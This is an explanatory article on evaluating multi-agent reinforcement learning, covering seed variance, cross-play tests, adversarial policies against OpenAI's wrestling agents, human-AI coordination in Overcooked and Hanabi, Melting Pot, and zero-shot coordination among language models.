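In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) removed most of this imbalance. They searched the same number of settings for each algorithm, trained for a comparable number of steps, and used ten seeds for the tasks in the two-dimensional world. MAPPO beat MADDPG in the communication task. Independent PPO matched or beat the older centralised methods, though it ended slightly below MAPPO in both tasks that required communication. Independent PPO agents could evidently learn to use messages without a centralised critic.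 The benchmarks measured reward, not whether the agents used the same tactics as in 2017.

A centralised critic helped more when agents saw little of the world and had to coordinate closely. In the warehouse, where robots see only the squares around them and can block each other in narrow passages, MAPPO scored far higher than independent PPO with four robots, but only slightly higher with two. In hide-and-seek, where walls hid much of the world, Baker and colleagues' agents made less progress when the critic had access only to what they saw. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant differences between kinds of critic on most common test tasks, and notes that many of these tasks hide little from the agents.

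### Seeds and settings

Reported results for the same algorithm can differ widely, as they did on a map in the video game StarCraft II where six units have to defeat 24. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, reported a win rate of 80% for independent PPO and quoted 0% for MAPPO from an anonymous paper. Yu and colleagues later reported 98% for independent PPO and 100% for MAPPO. The map and the names of the algorithms were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers implemented and tuned them.

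Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO did badly without clipping, the rule that limits how far a policy can move in one update. Lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect. They suggest that clipping helps each agent cope with changes in the other agents. Yu and colleagues found that reusing the same experience too often hurt performance. When they split each batch into four parts for training, MAPPO failed on every StarCraft map they selected. Training on the whole batch at once gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps.

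Training results can vary by chance even when the algorithm and settings stay the same. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). They reported only one of the 126 possible splits, so the result shows that five runs can mislead but not how often. They also ran three published implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on the same robot with the same network, and obtained average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205.

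These were single-agent experiments, and learners that also have to adapt to each other are unlikely to be more predictable. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. OpenAI used ten for its main MADDPG tasks, which was more than usual, and the gap between 84% and 32% is too large to dismiss as luck. The 5% difference in distance between navigating agents, based on three seeds, is much less certain.

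In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the result looked more certain with three runs than with 20. On another measure of sensitivity, changing only PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods from between 25 and 34 points to about 81 on one task, putting them ahead of a fourth method that had been leading.

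### Methods and standards in 2025 and 2026

Training agents with shared information and then having them act on local observations remains a standard approach. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) calls it the most common one and covers MADDPG, MAPPO and QMIX among its main methods. QMIX combines the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team. Guo and colleagues used PPO for their 2025 version of DeepMind's social dilemmas. *TANDEM* (2026) combines centralised and decentralised critics.

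Evaluation standards still vary widely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and recommends running several seeds. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) uses ten seeds per condition, compares runs with the same seed, and corrects its significance tests for multiple comparisons. *GARDEN* (2026), which designs rewards automatically, also uses ten matched seeds, while *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) averages its StarCraft results over five. *TANDEM* tests one trained policy per method on 100 new episodes, which shows how well those policies handle unfamiliar worlds but not whether the methods would rank the same way after retraining.

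More seeds make an average more reliable, but a team with a good average can still fail in some situations. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for these situations. One of its methods begins with 200 random starting positions and uses simulated evolution to find positions in which the trained agents earn the least reward.

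## Tests with unfamiliar opponents and partners

Agents that learn together adapt to each other, so a high score may reflect skill at the game or only familiarity with one partner. The simplest way to tell which is to pair agents that did not train together. DeepMind researchers did this in 2017, and others later ran similar tests with OpenAI's wrestling agents, with people and with language models.

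### Swapping partners between runs

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained the same pair of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. Player 1 from each run then played with player 2 from every run. The results form a table called a joint-policy correlation matrix. In this invented example with three runs, each number is the two players' combined reward.

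| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A | 30 | 18 | 21 |
| Player 1 from run B | 20 | 32 | 19 |
| Player 1 from run C | 22 | 20 | 28 |

The pairs on the diagonal, which trained together, average a reward of 30, and the other six pairs average 20. The proportional loss is therefore (30 − 20)/30, or 33%. All the players had the same training, so the loss comes only from pairing players from different runs.

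The researchers measured this loss in three small games. In laser tag, an agent earns 1 point for hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the target back to a starting point. The apple game has no beam. In the path game, the agents score when both have reached their destinations. The last column shows the loss after the researchers' remedy.

| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss | Loss with the remedy |
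|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

A hit in laser tag costs the target no points, so the loss in combined reward means that unfamiliar opponents hit each other less often overall. This may be because each agent had learned where its usual opponent tended to go. The loss was larger on bigger maps, where agents saw a smaller part of the map. Swapping partners made almost no difference in the other two games, presumably because those games required little coordination.

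The remedy is to train against a mixture of policies. Each player has a collection of policies, and a program plays the collections against each other to fill in a payoff table. It uses the table to calculate how often each policy should appear as an opponent, for example 20%, 30% and 50% of the time for three policies. A new policy then learns to do as well as possible against that mixture and joins the collection, and the process repeats. Every policy keeps a minimum share of the mixture, so a new policy cannot ignore the old ones. The method becomes independent learning if the latest policy has the whole share, and fictitious play if all earlier policies have equal shares. Fictitious play resembles Bansal and colleagues' practice of drawing opponents from the whole training history.

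Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster version that trains ten levels of policies in parallel. On the largest laser tag map, the combined reward of agents that had not trained together rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while partners that had trained together scored slightly less than before. In the path game, where training together had made little difference, the method lowered the score of unfamiliar partners to 91, from 106 for independent learners.

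### Winning without standing up

OpenAI's wrestlers had trained against many earlier versions of their opponents, which should have made them harder to surprise. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for opponents that could still beat them. They took the policies OpenAI had published for sumo, blocking and penalty kicks and kept them fixed. A fixed opponent, called the victim, is part of the environment, so learning to beat it is an ordinary single-agent problem. The adversary trained with PPO and was rewarded for winning. It could play against the victim as often as it liked but had no access to the victim's network weights.

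The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. An adversary needed 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In the blocking game, the adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for OpenAI's own blocker. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in the penalty game did not stand up either.

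In the sumo game, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, a smaller share than ordinary opponents won. Gleave and colleagues counted a fall before any contact as a defeat, but OpenAI had counted it as a draw, so some of the adversary's wins might have been draws in the original game.

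To test whether any strange opponent would have confused the victims, the researchers used opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games in sumo and blocking, so strangeness alone does not explain the adversary's success there. They won between 30% and 50% of penalty games, which makes the adversary's success in that game less impressive.

In the most informative test, the researchers hid the opponent from the runner by giving it a constant false reading that placed the blocker in a typical starting position. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, since its body was just as much in the way when the runner could not see it. The result also shows that whether the sighted or the blinded runner does better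 depends on the opponent.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to get past the normal blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half before retraining. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first adversary had. They used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them, so retraining did remove the original weakness.

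These results show that competition had not taught the agents to run, block or wrestle in general. A runner with a general ability to get past obstacles would not collapse when it saw an opponent lying down. The results also show that the runner and its original opponent were not at an equilibrium, since a different blocker could do much better against the same runner. DeepMind's professional testers had found weaknesses in the capture-the-flag agents in a similar way.

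The results are compatible with the claim that the agents had learned to fight, since the runner still got past a normal blocker about half the time and no reward specified how. Adversaries also did poorly against sumo ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of joint positions that an ant's opponent can manipulate, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

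### Cooking with people

A competent agent can only benefit from an opponent's mistakes when rewards are opposed, but when rewards are shared, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the game with opposed rewards, the agent picks the option that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 when the person errs. In the game with shared rewards, it picks the option that could bring 8, but both players get 1 when the person errs. They therefore doubted that successes in Dota 2 and capture the flag showed an ability to cooperate with people, since the mixed teams of people and agents could have succeeded because of the agents' individual skill.

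They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which individual skill is not enough. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it to earn a shared reward of 20. The game's five kitchens pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks collide, and another separates them so that neither can make soup alone.

One group of agents learned by self-play and another by population-based training, the method behind the capture-the-flag agents. For a third group, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. These agents trained with a network that imitated the players in the first set. The researchers then tested all the agents with a second network, which imitated the players in the other set. The agents from self-play and population-based training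 did extremely well with agents like themselves but much worse with this simulated person. The third group did better with it.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. Those who played with an agent from the third group scored significantly higher on average than those who played with either other type. The advantage appeared in three kitchens, while in the other two the agent did about as well as the better of the other two types. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, for example, they learned which route the self-play agent kept taking and stayed out of its way.

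The self-play agents failed mostly because they relied on habits from training. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. The rules don't favour either direction, so the agents had settled on this convention during training. They had learned to coordinate only with partners that shared their conventions.

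### Conventions that a stranger cannot guess

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without any practice together. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and always earn 1. Agents from separate runs usually settle on different levers, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the others.

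Other-play makes agents find that lever. Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest joint reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all symmetries φ, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that pulls one of them matches its shuffled partner only one time in nine, while the tenth lever always stays in place. In practice, the program gives each agent a different random relabelling in every training episode.

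The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or number. The highest possible score is 25. The colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and had agents from different runs play together.

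| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so no one could have seen the difference from training results alone. One self-play agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. The added task of predicting whether their own cards were playable helped agents even more than other-play, presumably because it tied their play to facts about the cards.

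Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. That earlier agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so a high score with similarly trained agents does not guarantee a high score with people. The newer agent also had a modified network and training set-up, so the two agents differed in more than other-play.

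Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be very hard to find. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for this list by training a series of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried this approach without success, but it gave competitive results when all the levels trained at the same time. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the program learns the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

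### Melting Pot

Overcooked and Hanabi test only shared rewards. Melting Pot, DeepMind's benchmark and the source of most of the games in SocialJax, also tests opposed and mixed rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in which agents play a game they know with a "background population" of trained agents they have never met. In Clean Up, for example, one background agent cleans the river only when others are cleaning. In some scenarios a few strangers join a group of the tested agents, and in others a few tested agents join a group of strangers. The score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. The first version had 21 games and more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the benchmark to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios,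 and allowed players to have different roles.

The 2021 results are directly relevant to the earlier experiments with mixed rewards. Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of learners, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared all rewards. In a many-player Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial learners did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training but performed close to random in the tests. They had met only cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves, and unfamiliar defectors exploited them. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. The researchers conclude that agents need to be able to switch between selfishness and cooperation depending on the situation.

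Another test filled every place in a game with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. Agents from some successful groups did badly because they had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work. A division of labour that may look like mature teamwork during training also makes a group depend on having the right members.

### Training with varied partners

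If agents fail with strangers because they trained with too few partners, training with a more varied set should help. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this in the cooking game with a method called fictitious co-play. The method first trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of them at several stages, to include both clumsy and skilled partners. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all of them. It scored significantly higher with unfamiliar agents and with people than agents trained by self-play, with an ordinary population or with a model that imitates people. People also preferred it as a partner.

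Carroll and colleagues had considered whether the imitation of a person in the 2019 experiment helped agents only by exposing them to more varied situations, and thought it unlikely. Since varied artificial partners worked better than an imitation of people, variety probably explains more of the benefit than they expected.

But the kind of variation among training partners matters. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The agent's training partners all tried to maximise the same reward, so it had never met one with its own preference. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on deliberately different conventions played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of four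 agents to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

More recent methods also have the agent adjust to its partner during play, or train it in varied kitchens. The agent in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) keeps estimating what kind of partner it has. When the partner changed halfway through a game, a version that could not revise its first estimate lost a notable part of its reward. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied kitchens in training, and its agents outscored those from earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar agents and with simulated people. Varied training clearly helps, but most of this evidence comes from a few small kitchens in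 one game and does not show how well the agents would cooperate in a different task.

### Language models paired with strangers

Language models have read a great deal about how people coordinate, which might give them an advantage here. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine simple tasks, including a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light to signal to Bob without losing points. Both players gain 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. "Light on" could mean either animal, so signalling to a stranger who is equally likely to use either code earns 0 on average, and Alice should let Bob see the animal instead.

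Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice was arbitrary but said that "on" usually meant the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, thought it natural for "on" to mean the dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, the share of games in which it paid fell from about 75% to 5%. It then turned the light on for both animals, so its partner could learn nothing from it. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pay more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2.

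Words give language models a way to coordinate that ordinary learning agents lack, and this can help or hurt. In one task, models that wrote programs to play the game nearly always agreed, because they all matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. But in a version of the lever game, some models chose the lever with the slightly higher reward and others chose the one marked with a big red arrow. Alphabetical order can also change with the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Katze" comes after "Hund" in German.

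Hayler and colleagues then applied the idea behind other-play by adding a short instruction to the prompts to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace. With this instruction, the models consistently paid in Cat & Dog. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine tasks, and GPT-5.2 in five. But the instruction also made the models too cautious in tasks where they could have established a convention during play. It also works only if the developers of both agents adopt it, so the partners are no longer complete strangers.

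*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) finds that language-model agents also coordinate worse when one reasons more steps ahead about its partner than the other does. It proposes an agent that adjusts its depth of reasoning to match its partner's.

The closest successor to Melting Pot for mixed rewards is a 2024 contest that Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Entrants wrote the code that organises an agent's memory and prompts, without knowing the situations or partners the agent would face in the final round. The agents had some success at haggling but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.
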